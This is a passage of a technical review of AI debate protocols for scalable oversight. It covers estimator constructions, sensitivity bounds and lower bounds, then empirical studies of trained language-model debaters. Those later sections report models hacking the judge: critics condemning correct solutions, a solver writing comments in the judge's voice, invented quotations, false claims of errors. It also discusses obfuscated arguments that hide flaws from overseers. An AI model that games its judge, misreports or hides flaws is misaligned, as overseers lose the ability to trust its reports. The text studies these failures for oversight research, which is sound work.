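The subclaims may be too hard for anyone to answer, so it isn't obvious that a suitable estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that one does by constructing it for a fixed prover. They start with an estimator that gives every combination of answers the same probability, then look for a test that the prover could use against it.

One test might be to pick the largest trial and say that its probability is too low. If large trials are sound 90% of the time and the estimator gives them 50%, the prover will profit on average. The estimator then adjusts its probabilities slightly to reduce this profit, and the search for a useful test begins again. These corrections are steps of online gradient descent, a standard method for reducing errors gradually.

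A known result about the method shows that the estimator needs at most 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections, where q is the number of subclaims and δ is the smallest advantage that counts. With nine subclaims and a δ of 0.01, the limit is about 46 million. It doesn't depend on how hard the subclaims are. When no useful test remains, the estimator may still be far from the truth on particular subclaims, as it is with the factors of RSA-2048, but the prover can't tell which ones.

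Nobody can carry out this construction, because checking whether a test works against the current estimator requires comparing the estimator's probabilities with the true answers, which take exponential computing power to calculate. An AI given the finished list of corrections could apply it by calling the prover at each step, without knowing any of the true answers. The proof shows that a list of limited length exists, but provides no feasible way to produce it.

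Developers would have to hope that ordinary training on debate results finds an estimator that is about as good. There is some evidence that it may not. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that trained agents exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that conveyed no information.

### How big the numbers are

The estimator's computation is at most proportional to

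q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. The factor 2^(3q) makes it eight times as large with every added subclaim. It comes to 32,768 for five subclaims, about a billion for ten and about 10¹⁸ for twenty. The estimator has to pay this price because it gives a probability to each of the 2^q combinations of answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat q as a small constant.

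Suppose each claim in an argument rests on a majority vote of nine subclaims, all of them true. Five would have to be wrong to reverse the vote, so ρ is 9/5, or 1.8. With five levels, the tree has 9⁵ = 59,049 leaves. An honest prover earns at least 1/1.8⁶, or about 0.03 points. The theorem guarantees that the prover answers 95% of questions correctly at equilibrium only if provability and stability each fail on no more than about one question in 3,400.

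If the question is 1,000 bits long and the constant that the formula leaves out is 1, the estimator needs about 3 × 10²⁰ steps, each of which may call the prover. Going through all 59,049 leaves would take far less computation. With these settings, the estimator needs fewer steps than there are leaves only once the tree has 45 levels and nearly 10⁴³ leaves.

These figures are upper limits from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less. Neural networks also don't usually store a separate number for each combination of answers. But the calculation shows that "comparable" computing power in the theorem refers to how the two sides' computing requirements grow in very large arguments, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will be comparable for arguments of a practical size.

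The theorem is more encouraging about how many debates training would take. If an opponent picked subclaims at random in a tree with one false leaf, it would need 59,049 debates on average to catch the lie once. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that their protocol produces a useful training signal after a number of debates proportional to ρᵈ, which here is 1.8⁵, or about 19.

### Where stable arguments might come from

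In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that an argument has a stable version whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support each of its leaves. The proof adapts John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines out of unreliable parts, which is to repeat each part and take a majority vote.

If each of three studies has a 10% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. With nine studies, it is wrong about 0.09% of the time. If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, relying on the majority of nine such studies for each step, instead of on one study, raises the chance that the whole argument holds from 0.003% to about 91%.

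However, the nine studies might all have used the same faulty batch of the drug. Each would still be wrong 10% of the time, but they would all be wrong together, so the majority would also be wrong 10% of the time. An unreviewed forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate’s stability construction*, analyzes how correlated errors affect the 2025 theorem. With a correlation of even 0.01 between errors, any number of studies is worth no more than 100 independent ones.

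A judge who examines the studies one at a time can't detect this, since each has the same error rate whether or not the errors are linked. The 2025 paper acknowledged that questions to the judge can't verify independence, so somebody has to establish it by other means. For drug trials, that might mean tracing where each team got its patients and pills. Establishing independence is harder when a single model has gathered all the evidence, because one mistaken assumption could affect everything it selects. Brown-Cohen and Irving asked if a person shown three pieces of evidence could even tell whether they were independent.

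The 2026 correction makes this a bigger problem, because stability now has to hold however the errors are correlated. An estimator that is off by 10 percentage points on each of nine sound studies can claim that five of them fail together. The majority then fails up to 18% of the time, compared with 0.09% if the errors are independent. For the argument with 100 steps, ρ is 100 if each step rests on one study and 180 if each rests on nine. The extra studies make the conclusion more likely to be true, but under these rules they don't make it easier for an honest prover to defend. The corrected paper no longer includes the theorem on independent evidence.

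### Does it solve the original problem?

When the paper came out, Barnes called its technical work impressive, but she didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive methods. She found the title, which begins "Avoiding Obfuscation", a bit misleading and expected it to change in the next version, but the corrected paper still has it.

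Her main point was that the protocol doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano published, such as the long honest arguments about physics. She read the 2025 definition of stability as requiring a claim to be less uncertain than its most uncertain subclaim. This requirement rules out any argument in which errors build up, including every proof that needs all its steps.

Her objection still holds under the corrected definition, although her description no longer fits exactly because errors may grow by a factor of ρ at each level. If a claim needs all q of its subclaims to be true, ρ equals q, and the honest reward shrinks to 1/qᵈ⁺¹. For the bridge, with one split into 1,000 steps, the reward is a millionth of a point. The protocol then has no advantage over letting an opponent pick steps at random.

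The researcher Jacob Pfau asked Barnes why she wasn't more impressed. He thought that even if she had always seen obfuscation as a threat only to completeness, the new work should still significantly change the views of most people who knew about the problem. He also wondered whether she thought that proving a small estimator exists was too weak a result to matter in practice. Barnes answered that the unsolved examples were the key point.

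Both positions are reasonable because they start from different comparisons. A judge could already get soundness by refusing every long argument. Prover-estimator debate improves on that by accepting long arguments that are stable, even when the judge sees only one path through them. The size of the improvement depends on whether most of what people want to know has a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and Irving conceded in their announcement that they had not resolved this question, and Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment.

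When a reader asked for a claim without a stable argument, Barnes also replied that stability isn't the only consideration. A less stable argument can be acceptable if it is more compact. Barnes's criterion is how quickly the judge gets evidence about which debater is lying as the debate moves down the tree. By this criterion, a conjunctive argument with ten steps is not a big problem, because someone can check every step.

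Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention the hopeful possibility that relevant questions fall into two groups. A mathematical claim depends on every step of its proof, but a prover could be required to submit the proof to Lean. A scientific claim rests on a lot of noisy evidence, and prover-estimator debate could handle it. The bridge doesn't fit neatly into either group, because its safety depends on every main support and inspections of the supports can be wrong.

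Pfau proposed a way to measure how often stable arguments are available. Two debaters would see a textbook's proof of theorem X, which the judge couldn't see, and argue about whether it uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is correct but wouldn't appear in any textbook, so the honest one would have to explain what makes a proof natural. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence on such a question would look like. Irving wanted more data sets designed to provoke obfuscated arguments, because he thought most experiments since 2020 had been too weak to detect the problem.

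### What the estimator has to know

The protocol also depends on the estimator knowing what the prover knows. Suppose the prover made a large number by multiplying two primes, and so knows which of ten intervals contains the smaller one. An estimator without this knowledge assigns a 90% probability to each claim that an interval contains no factor. The prover picks the interval with the factor, says that 90% is too high, and gains 0.9 times the stake. Because the first answer has the lowest stake, the prover can do well in the debate even after falsely claiming that the number is prime.

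The soundness theorem avoids this by letting the estimator call the prover's strategy as often as needed. An estimator that can see which interval the prover would attack can lower that probability in advance. Irving suggested that in training, where the two sides would be the same model or similar ones, the estimator should also be able to see the prover's thoughts or context.

The judge's mistakes are a separate problem. The commenter Charlie Steiner asked what happens if people consistently rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses among them, so it can word them so that the judge gives inconsistent answers. The estimator then loses whether it predicts those answers or stays consistent and disagrees with the judge.

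Irving replied that debate is a shortcut to the result people would reach by working through the whole tree. If that result would be bad because they make the same error throughout, reaching it faster doesn't help. Some protocols might tolerate certain kinds of consistent error, but he called such error a big issue that needed more work. He worried, for example, about many organisations' plan to use such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research. People love to be optimistic that a new safety scheme might work, he wrote, so an AI that proposes one would be arguing before a judge who wants to believe it.

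## How sensitive can an argument be and still be checked?

Prover-estimator debate needs an estimator that gives sensible probabilities to claims nobody can settle, and there may be no practical way to train one. In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a protocol without an estimator. The opponent calculates how easily a few hidden errors could overturn the argument. If this is too easy, the opponent rejects the argument. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, so it doesn't need an opinion about which subclaim is false. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if the only way to learn what a person would say is to ask them.

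Both results concern fractional block sensitivity, ρ, the quantity behind the stability condition in prover-estimator debate.

### How many errors a lie needs

Suppose an AI agent defends a modelling assumption in a social science paper by citing the literature. Everyone has agreed that the assumption is acceptable if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and the agent claims that 66 do. If the assumption isn't acceptable, at most 49 of the papers do, so at least 17 of the agent's 66 claims are false. An opponent that checks one of those claims at random has at least a 17 in 66 chance, slightly more than 1 in 4, of finding a false one.

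In a case like this, ρ is 1 divided by that chance, or about 3.9. For a two-thirds majority of a very large literature, it is 4. If the agent claims that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, one false claim would change the result, so ρ is 50.

| Papers claimed in favour, out of 99 | False claims needed to change the result | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
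| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

A claim that needs all n of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of n, which is 1,000 for the safe bridge. The opposite claim, that the bridge is unsafe because a particular support is cracked, is much easier to check. Its ρ is 1, since the opponent only has to look at that support.

Some subclaims matter more than others. Suppose a drug can go on sale if its factory passes inspection and at least two of its three trials are sound, and the arguer says all four subclaims are true. An opponent that picks each subclaim a quarter of the time would catch a lie about the factory in only 25% of debates. If it instead picks the factory 40% of the time and each trial 20%, it has a 40% chance of catching a lie about the factory, and the same chance of catching a lie if two trials are unsound. No other set of probabilities guarantees more than 40%, so ρ is 1/0.4, or 2.5.

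The general definition uses sensitive blocks. A set of subclaims is a sensitive block if changing the answers to all of them at once would change the conclusion. In the drug example, the factory alone is one, and so is any pair of trials. The opponent gives each subclaim i a weight tᵢ, which can't be negative, and solves a linear program:

minimise t₁ + t₂ + … + t_q, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1.

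The smallest possible total is ρ, and the opponent picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/ρ. The factory gets a weight of 1 and each trial a weight of 1/2, for a total of 2.5.

A dishonest arguer can limit the chance of picking a false subclaim to the same 40%. It lies about the factory in 40% of debates and about each of the three pairs of trials in 20%. Every subclaim is then false in exactly 40% of debates, so no way of picking one can do better. *Low-Sensitivity Functions from Unambiguous Certificates* (2016) describes these two calculations as packing sensitive blocks and hitting them. By a standard theorem about linear programs, they always give the same value.

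### A random pick that catches lies

The debate follows these rules:

1. The arguer answers the main question.
2. It splits the question into subclaims and says whether each one is true. It loses if these answers don't imply its main answer under a rule that everyone accepted in advance.
3. The opponent calculates ρ for the split. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the arguer loses.
4. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim using the calculated probabilities, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for that subclaim.
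5. After d splits, the judge decides the leaf. The arguer wins if it gave the same answer as the judge.

An honest arguer wins every debate if it can answer all the subclaims and keep every split below the limit.

The proof that lies get caught is short. Suppose the arguer's answer to the current claim is wrong, and consider all the subclaims that it also answered wrongly. Correcting them would change the conclusion, so they form a sensitive block. Their weights add up to at least 1, and all the weights together add up to at most ρ. The opponent therefore picks one of the wrong answers with a probability of at least 1/ρ. The arguer must then defend that wrong answer, and the same reasoning applies to the next split. After d splits, the arguer loses with a probability of at least

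(1/ρ)ᵈ = ρ⁻ᵈ.

Unlike in prover-estimator debate, an arguer that knows more than its opponent has no advantage here, because even unlimited computing power wouldn't let it predict a random pick.

The opponent needs so little knowledge that an ordinary program could play its part, provided the program can calculate the weights. Calculating them is easy for a majority vote, because all the papers count equally. It could be much harder for an irregular rule, since 99 subclaims have about 6 × 10²⁹ subsets and any of them might be a sensitive block.

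With 99 subclaims per split and three levels, the tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. If the limit on ρ is 4, a wrong answer loses each debate with a probability of at least 1/64, so the chance that it loses at least once in 300 debates is about 99%. Only 300 debates are enough because the arguer can't limit its false claims to a single leaf. If it claims 66 of the 99 votes at every split, at least 17 of them must be false each time, which makes at least 17³ = 4,913 false leaves.

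These figures assume the judge is always right about leaves. If the judge makes random mistakes on 1% of them, an honest arguer has only about a 5% chance of winning all 300 debates. Developers would instead have to compare loss rates, which would be about 1% for an honest arguer and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one. Telling these rates apart reliably takes more debates.

The new protocol mainly reduces the debaters' computation. Doubly-efficient debate could settle the same question with a single query to the judge, but the debaters would have to go through all 970,299 leaves. In the new protocol, the arguer answers 297 subclaims per debate, or 89,100 in 300 debates. With ten levels, there would be about 9 × 10¹⁹ leaves, far too many to go through. But a single debate in the new protocol might then catch a wrong answer only one time in a million. Reaching 99% confidence would take about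 4.8 million debates, and the judge would have to decide a leaf in each.

Debate saves no work on a purely conjunctive argument. If every split needs all 99 subclaims to be true, ρ is 99, and the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to 1 in 970,299. Catching one with 99% probability would take about 4.5 million debates, which is more work than checking every leaf once. If ρ were limited to 4, the arguer would lose at the first split, even if its argument was correct.

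### What changes from prover-estimator debate

Both protocols cover the same class of problems, those in which an honest arguer can answer its own subclaims and keep ρ low. In both, the number of debates needed grows roughly as ρᵈ. But the new guarantee holds for each question, whereas the earlier one held only on average over many questions.

Honesty is also a dominant strategy, meaning it is each side's best choice no matter what the other does. Prover-estimator debate instead relies on a leader-follower equilibrium, so a good estimator has to adapt to the prover it faces. Li and colleagues expect a dominant strategy to make training much more stable, but their paper contains no training experiment.

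The new protocol can also handle splits into more subclaims. The bound on the estimator's work grew eightfold with each added subclaim, whereas the new opponent can handle 99 papers with a simple count.

However, the guarantee doesn't use anything the opponent knows about the subject, even though an opponent that recognises a false subclaim can pick it. In the prime-counting debate, both halves of each split must be right, so ρ is 2 and the guarantee is no better than guessing at every split.

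### Why no checker can do much better

Li and colleagues proved a lower bound that generalizes their limit on finding one false leaf among 1,024. The checker still sees the whole tree and has an honest opponent's help, but can also question the arguer, choosing each question after hearing the previous answers. If ρ is at least some given value at every split of a sound argument, and the checker asks for m human judgements, then there is a flawed version of the argument that the checker accepts almost as often as the sound one. The two acceptance probabilities differ by at most m/ρᵈ.

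To be right 99% of the time about both versions, the checker must ask at least 0.98 × ρᵈ questions. With ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, that minimum is 63, while the protocol uses about 300. This difference matters in practice, but both numbers grow as ρᵈ.

The proof uses the dishonest arguer's side of the linear program. The arguer can spread its possible lies so thinly that, whatever the checker plans to ask, at least one possible lie will probably escape all m questions. Until the checker asks about a changed answer, it sees what it would see for the sound argument. The bound applies to each tree, so a checker can't get around it by avoiding a few unusually bad ones.

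The proof also assumes black-box access to human judgement. The checker can learn a person's answer to a question only by asking, not by inferring it from answers to other questions. Real judgements are more predictable. A reviewer who rejects one paper for picking its most surprising subgroup result will probably reject another for the same reason. A checker that could use such patterns might need to ask fewer questions.

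The bound counts the opponent's questions as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict it, because the opponent there works out every leaf's answer before the judge looks at one. The bound also leaves out knowledge the opponent has from another source, such as a quick way to count primes. Li and colleagues suggest that a better protocol might exploit what the opponent can solve, or relax the black-box assumption. They think it's implausible that anyone could read the "code" behind a person's judgement, but other kinds of structure might help.

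This is the most precise formal statement of the obstacle so far. Barnes and Christiano had argued only informally that trust in an argument depends on how well a random search would find its flaws. Li and colleagues calculated how likely the best random search is to succeed, and proved that choosing questions more cleverly can't do much better.

### Can one prover do it alone?

The judge may not need a second AI if the opponent only picks at random, but the impossibility result of Barbara and colleagues shows that the judge cannot always do without one. If a computation takes t steps and can query a black box with random answers, a checker may need a number of queries proportional to t.

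The proof uses a cheating prover that pretends one of the black box's answers is the opposite and otherwise does what an honest prover would do. Questioning the prover doesn't expose the cheating, because its replies all fit the altered answer. Assuming the prover has limited computing power doesn't help either, because cheating takes almost no extra work.

Barbara and colleagues also considered claims that something exists, such as a molecule that passes a long list of tests. In general, a proof of such a claim can't be much shorter than a description of the molecule, even if the checker can ask many more questions.

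In July 2026 Chen and colleagues published protocols for their two exceptions, robust computations and oracles with algebraic structure. For a computation that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers, the simplest protocol has three steps:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question and answer. It sends the checker a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which prevents it from changing the record later.
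2. The prover uses a known cryptographic method to show that a record with this fingerprint leads to the claimed result. The answers in the record could still be false.
3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the human judge those questions.

If the result is wrong, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be false. When ε is 1%, the checker asks 200 questions and misses all the false answers at most 13% of the time. Another 200 questions bring this below 2%. A record of a billion entries needs no more questions than a record of a million. This version assumes the prover can't break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues have another version without that assumption, but it needs much more communication.

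Li and colleagues point out that if a computation is robust, meaning it tolerates some fraction ε of wrong answers, ρ can't be much more than 1/ε. But a computation can have a low ρ without being robust. Suppose the drug needs a factory inspection and a majority of 999 trials, all of which are sound. One false answer about the factory changes the result, so the computation doesn't tolerate even 0.1% of its answers being wrong. Yet ρ is only about 3, because the opponent can ask about the factory a third of the time and spread its other questions over the trials.

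The single-prover protocol also needs a complete description of the computation in advance, whereas Li and colleagues' arguer can decide how to split a claim during the debate. Chen and colleagues leave open how to check an AI on a task that nobody knows how to describe as a computation.

When the oracle has algebraic structure, the checker needs only one query. The prover encodes its questions as a polynomial G and the answers as a polynomial F. If the oracle is itself a polynomial O of low degree, honest answers satisfy

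F(u) = O(G(u))

for every number u in the system they use. The checker tests one random u. As in the proof of IP = PSPACE, even one false answer makes the test fail almost everywhere. A purely conjunctive argument can therefore pass this check if it is sound.

Anyone can extend a database into such a polynomial, but its value at a random point depends on every entry, so somebody trustworthy would have to process the whole database to calculate it. This case also doesn't cover human judgement, which has no known polynomial.

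*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) instead assumes that whoever answers a question also attaches a digital signature that nobody else can forge. The prover then shows that every answer it used has a valid signature, so the checker needs neither an opponent nor a robust computation. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (2026) uses signatures in a similar way to build proofs that the checker can verify without querying the oracle.

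Signatures would work even for the bridge, but an inspector would have to examine and sign for all 1,000 steps. This may be reasonable if the answers come from a database or a laboratory that has to run the tests anyway. Signatures save the checker's time but not the inspector's, and scalable oversight is meant to reduce the amount of human judgement needed.

### Which real arguments have a low ρ?

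Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be low in empirical science and law, where people combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, and high in mathematical proofs. This seems broadly right, but the field matters less than how evenly the evidence is divided. If 80 of 99 papers agree, ρ is 2.6, but it rises to 50 if they split 50 to 49. People often most want help with questions where the evidence is this closely split.

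A scientific argument can also become conjunctive further down. A paper may be correct only if its sample, measurements, statistics and several other things are all right. Suppose each of the 99 papers depends on ten such claims, and each of those on ten facts. If the top vote has a ρ of 4 and the lower two levels each have a ρ of 10, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie with a random pick is 1 in 4 × 10 × 10, or 1 in 400. The tree has 9,900 leaves, so this is about 25 times better than 1 in 9,900, and all of that gain comes from the vote at the top.

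Someone suing for negligence usually has to prove a duty, a breach of it, causation and damage. Since all four must hold, ρ is 4, the same as for a two-thirds majority. An argument with only this one split is easy to check, but a tree made entirely of such splits has 4ᵈ leaves, and random picks don't make it any easier to check.

Chen and colleagues use a harder example, a long contract, to explain why human checking is expensive, and they assume that every passage has to be correct. That example isn't robust as it stands, because one bad clause makes the contract unacceptable. Asking several people about each clause wouldn't make it robust, because every clause would still be essential. It's still an open question which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

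An arguer can sometimes lower ρ by defending a weaker claim. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses and the arguer says that each one is sound. The claim that all of them are sound has a ρ of 1,000, because it fails if even one of those answers is false. The claim that at least 900 are sound fails only if at least 101 answers are false, so its ρ is about 10. But the weaker claim allows up to 100 unsound clauses, so it gives little assurance to someone about to sign the contract.

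Engineers can also change the thing they are arguing about. If a bridge stays up whenever at least 900 of its 1,000 supports hold, the argument that it is safe also has a ρ of about 10. The spare supports make the bridge safer and its safety easier to check. A similar margin is harder to build into a program, where an attacker needs only one security hole.

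## Do trained language-model debaters learn to obfuscate?

Nobody knows yet whether trained debaters learn to obfuscate. Models trained to win debates have learned to bluff and to invent quotations. But no published debate experiment has measured how often an opponent that knows an answer is wrong can find the flawed step in the argument for it. Without that measurement, nobody can distinguish obfuscation from other dishonest ways of winning.

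### What would count as evidence

Suppose a debater wins by defending a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of them false. The argument would be obfuscated if the opponent knew the answer was false but neither debater could pick out the false subclaim more often than by guessing, about 10% of the time. To test the winning debater fairly, researchers would have to question a copy that still had all its private reasoning, since a debater that planted the flaw may have planned it in that reasoning.

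A wrong answer can also win for other reasons, which call for different remedies:

| Why the wrong answer won | Can the opponent find the flaw? | Can the author find it? | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated argument | no better than chance | no better than chance | new debate rules, or checking every step |
| Flaw hidden on purpose | rarely | yes | letting the opponent see the author's reasoning |
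| Weak opponent | rarely | sometimes | a better opponent, or more time |
| Judge hacking | usually | usually | a better judge |

Researchers can test for judge hacking by using an answer key instead of the judge to decide the final subclaim. If the honest side then wins, the judge was the problem. More time to think will usually help a weak opponent, whereas ten times as much computing power would barely help anyone factor RSA-2048.

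### Early debates about hidden texts

Khan and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used multiple-choice questions about long texts that only the debaters could read. Debate helped the judge, but *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too. Some of the advantage probably came from debaters quoting useful passages. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included mathematics, coding and logic problems with nothing hidden from the judge, and debate helped less on those.

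Neither paper trained its debaters by reinforcement learning. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, did train debaters on questions about hidden texts, and judges became 4 percentage points more accurate. They found no such gain from consultancy, in which a model argues for an answer without an opponent.

These hidden-text debates were a poor test for obfuscation. When a claim about a text of a few thousand words is wrong, some passage usually contradicts it, and a debater with the whole text can look for that passage.

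### Learning to win over the judge

Debaters have more chances to discover tricks when they play thousands of debates and are trained to repeat whatever wins. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games*, trained the model Qwen3-30B this way on hard competition mathematics. One copy proposed a solution, another criticised it, and in the longer version of the debate each spoke once more. A much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether to accept the solution.

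The solutions improved more than they did under consultancy. But after about 50 training steps in the longer version, the judge became much worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones, mainly because it rejected right ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language. It first agreed that a solution appeared correct, then attacked it in the final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

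The proposer could probably keep improving because training compared eight attempts at the same problem. A judge that accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones performs poorly, but right solutions still receive more reward on average.

This critic behaved like a dishonest debater who insists that a long, correct argument contains a flaw somewhere. However, each speech was limited to 768 tokens, roughly a page, so a competent judge could have checked the whole solution. This makes the result judge hacking rather than obfuscation. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. A stronger judge got worse in the same way, but more slowly. They report a single run of each version.

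Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran a similar experiment with stronger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to write comments in the judge's voice, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and later fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between 72.6% and that figure.

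This is the best evidence so far that debate training can work, but it depended on limiting criticisms to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default. When they weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply restored most of the lost accuracy.

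The experiment also suggests one reason a debater might not obfuscate. Kenton and colleagues told some solvers to give wrong answers, but during training those solvers went back to solving the problems correctly, probably because this was an easier way to win. This would not be true of problems the model can't solve. These solvers also got little practice at defending answers they knew to be false, the skill obfuscation requires.

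Neither team's debates continued on a chosen subclaim, so no argument tree could grow large enough to hide a flaw. The teams also didn't measure how often the critic's objection identified the real error.

People are open to judge hacking too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read a debate between AIs about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers had one side's speeches rewritten to add jargon, length, logical fallacies or an early claim meant to anchor the reader. The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward that side, whether or not it was right. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge. The fallacies weren't obfuscated flaws, since the prompts specified which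 kinds to use.

Carro and colleagues found that debate improved human judgements. They used Claude Opus 4.5 for both debaters, which argued assigned sides of factual questions, such as whether supersonic aircraft had ever been in commercial use, in three turns of at most 100 words each. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose with debate from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. The study did not train the debaters. It also couldn't have detected obfuscation, because the debaters' false claims were about particular facts that the opponent could simply correct.

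### Knowing that an answer is wrong

Elasky and colleagues measured whether the critic knew that an answer was wrong, which is one of the two things needed to test for obfuscation. They gave five pairs of models either programming problems or ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed and criticised answers, and the weaker one judged them. In three pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that weights recognising right and wrong answers equally. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at spotting them, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's objections without checking them.

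Speeches after the first criticism made no measurable difference. In June 2026 the same researchers added mathematics problems in a companion post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, and concluded that debate helps only if the judge is capable enough.

A critic can prove that a program is wrong by giving an input on which it fails. The judge can check that input even if nobody knows which line contains the bug, so tasks like this avoid the obfuscated arguments problem. An honest debater can't offer a similar test of whether a bridge is safe.

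Kenton and colleagues came closer in a side experiment, in which they used the answer key to train a critic in two ways. The critic learned well when they rewarded it for saying whether a solution was correct, but slowly when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the truth. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its votes too noisy. But a critic that could detect a wrong answer without being able to locate the error would also struggle to persuade the judge. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by checking whether the critic's objections named real errors. The judge seems the more likely cause, since a capable model can usually rework a competition solution line by line.

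Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) describes a way to imitate training without changing a model. For each question, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. They then studied the ones that did best with the judge. Each question took more than 50,000 calls to the model and cost about $500. On programming problems, selecting solutions that the judge rated highly lowered accuracy, and adding a critic corrected this. Selecting the strongest criticisms made no measurable difference. By contrast, preliminary runs convinced Kenton and colleagues that the critic had to learn alongside the solver.

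The Arcadia team also described a critic, Sonnet, failing to locate flaws. Sonnet couldn't reason privately before speaking, so it often listed several supposed errors and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which gave the judge good reason to doubt it. The failure seems to reflect a weak critic, because one that could think first would probably have left out the false alarms.

### Training a prover and an estimator

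Guan and Hou were the first to train language models on the full prover-estimator game, in which the estimator gives probabilities instead of having to find the flaw. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all very small by current standards, and questions about passages of several thousand words. The prover split the claim that a particular answer was correct into subclaims, then split one of those. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the final subclaims in place of a human.

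After every batch of debates, the researchers updated the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judges' verdicts. They updated the prover after every fifth batch. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover hardly changed, and its average reward stayed mostly below zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%.

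This estimator was very unsure about the subclaims because it was a weak opponent, since it had the passage and could have found the answers there. An obfuscated argument might also leave an estimator very unsure.

Guan and Hou's results don't establish their explanation for why training failed, which is that models don't readily learn the strategies the theory rewards and that scale isn't the only problem. Their prover barely changed, so it learned neither to obfuscate nor to argue honestly, and larger models might have learned both. Guan and Hou list small models and shallow trees among their limitations. They also say that they didn't build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation.

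### Critics that invent a flaw

Work on mathematical proofs comes closest to providing the missing measurement. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to list the problems in a proof and then score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first they rewarded the model for matching human experts' scores, so it could get full marks by correctly giving a flawed proof a 0 while citing an error that wasn't there.

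The researchers then trained another model to check whether the problems listed in each criticism were real and justified the score, and they included its verdict in the reward. Li and colleagues describe this method as a debate-like form of training. The average quality of the criticisms, as rated by the checking model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. A critic's ability to recognise a bad proof can therefore differ from its ability to say what is wrong with it, and a debate experiment that records only who won would not show this difference.

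The training could also reward obfuscation, because the model that writes the proofs gets a higher reward when the critic finds nothing wrong. In the last two rounds of training, an automatic process labelled a proof as correct if repeated checks turned up no confirmed problem, so it would have labelled an obfuscated proof as correct.

There is no sign that the model learned to obfuscate. Human experts gave its final proofs 118 out of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. When the model failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify the real gaps in its own proof, which the author of an obfuscated argument can't do. But an expert can check a competition proof from beginning to end, so these proofs are unlikely to contain flaws that experts can't find.

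Several tests measure whether a model can find an error. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a collection of AI-written solutions in which people marked every step as right or wrong. It tests separately whether a model recognises a wrong solution and whether it can name the first wrong step. *FaithSieve* (2026) makes the same distinction. Debate researchers could use the same two scores. If an opponent recognised 95% of false arguments but named the flawed step in only 10% of them, the difference would be a reason to suspect obfuscation.

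*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses *Hard2Verify*'s 200 proofs to test a method that rewrites a proof as separate blocks and checks each one. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), a model found the errors in 8 of 10 invalid proofs. The other two proofs presented unfamiliar false mathematics in a rigorous form.

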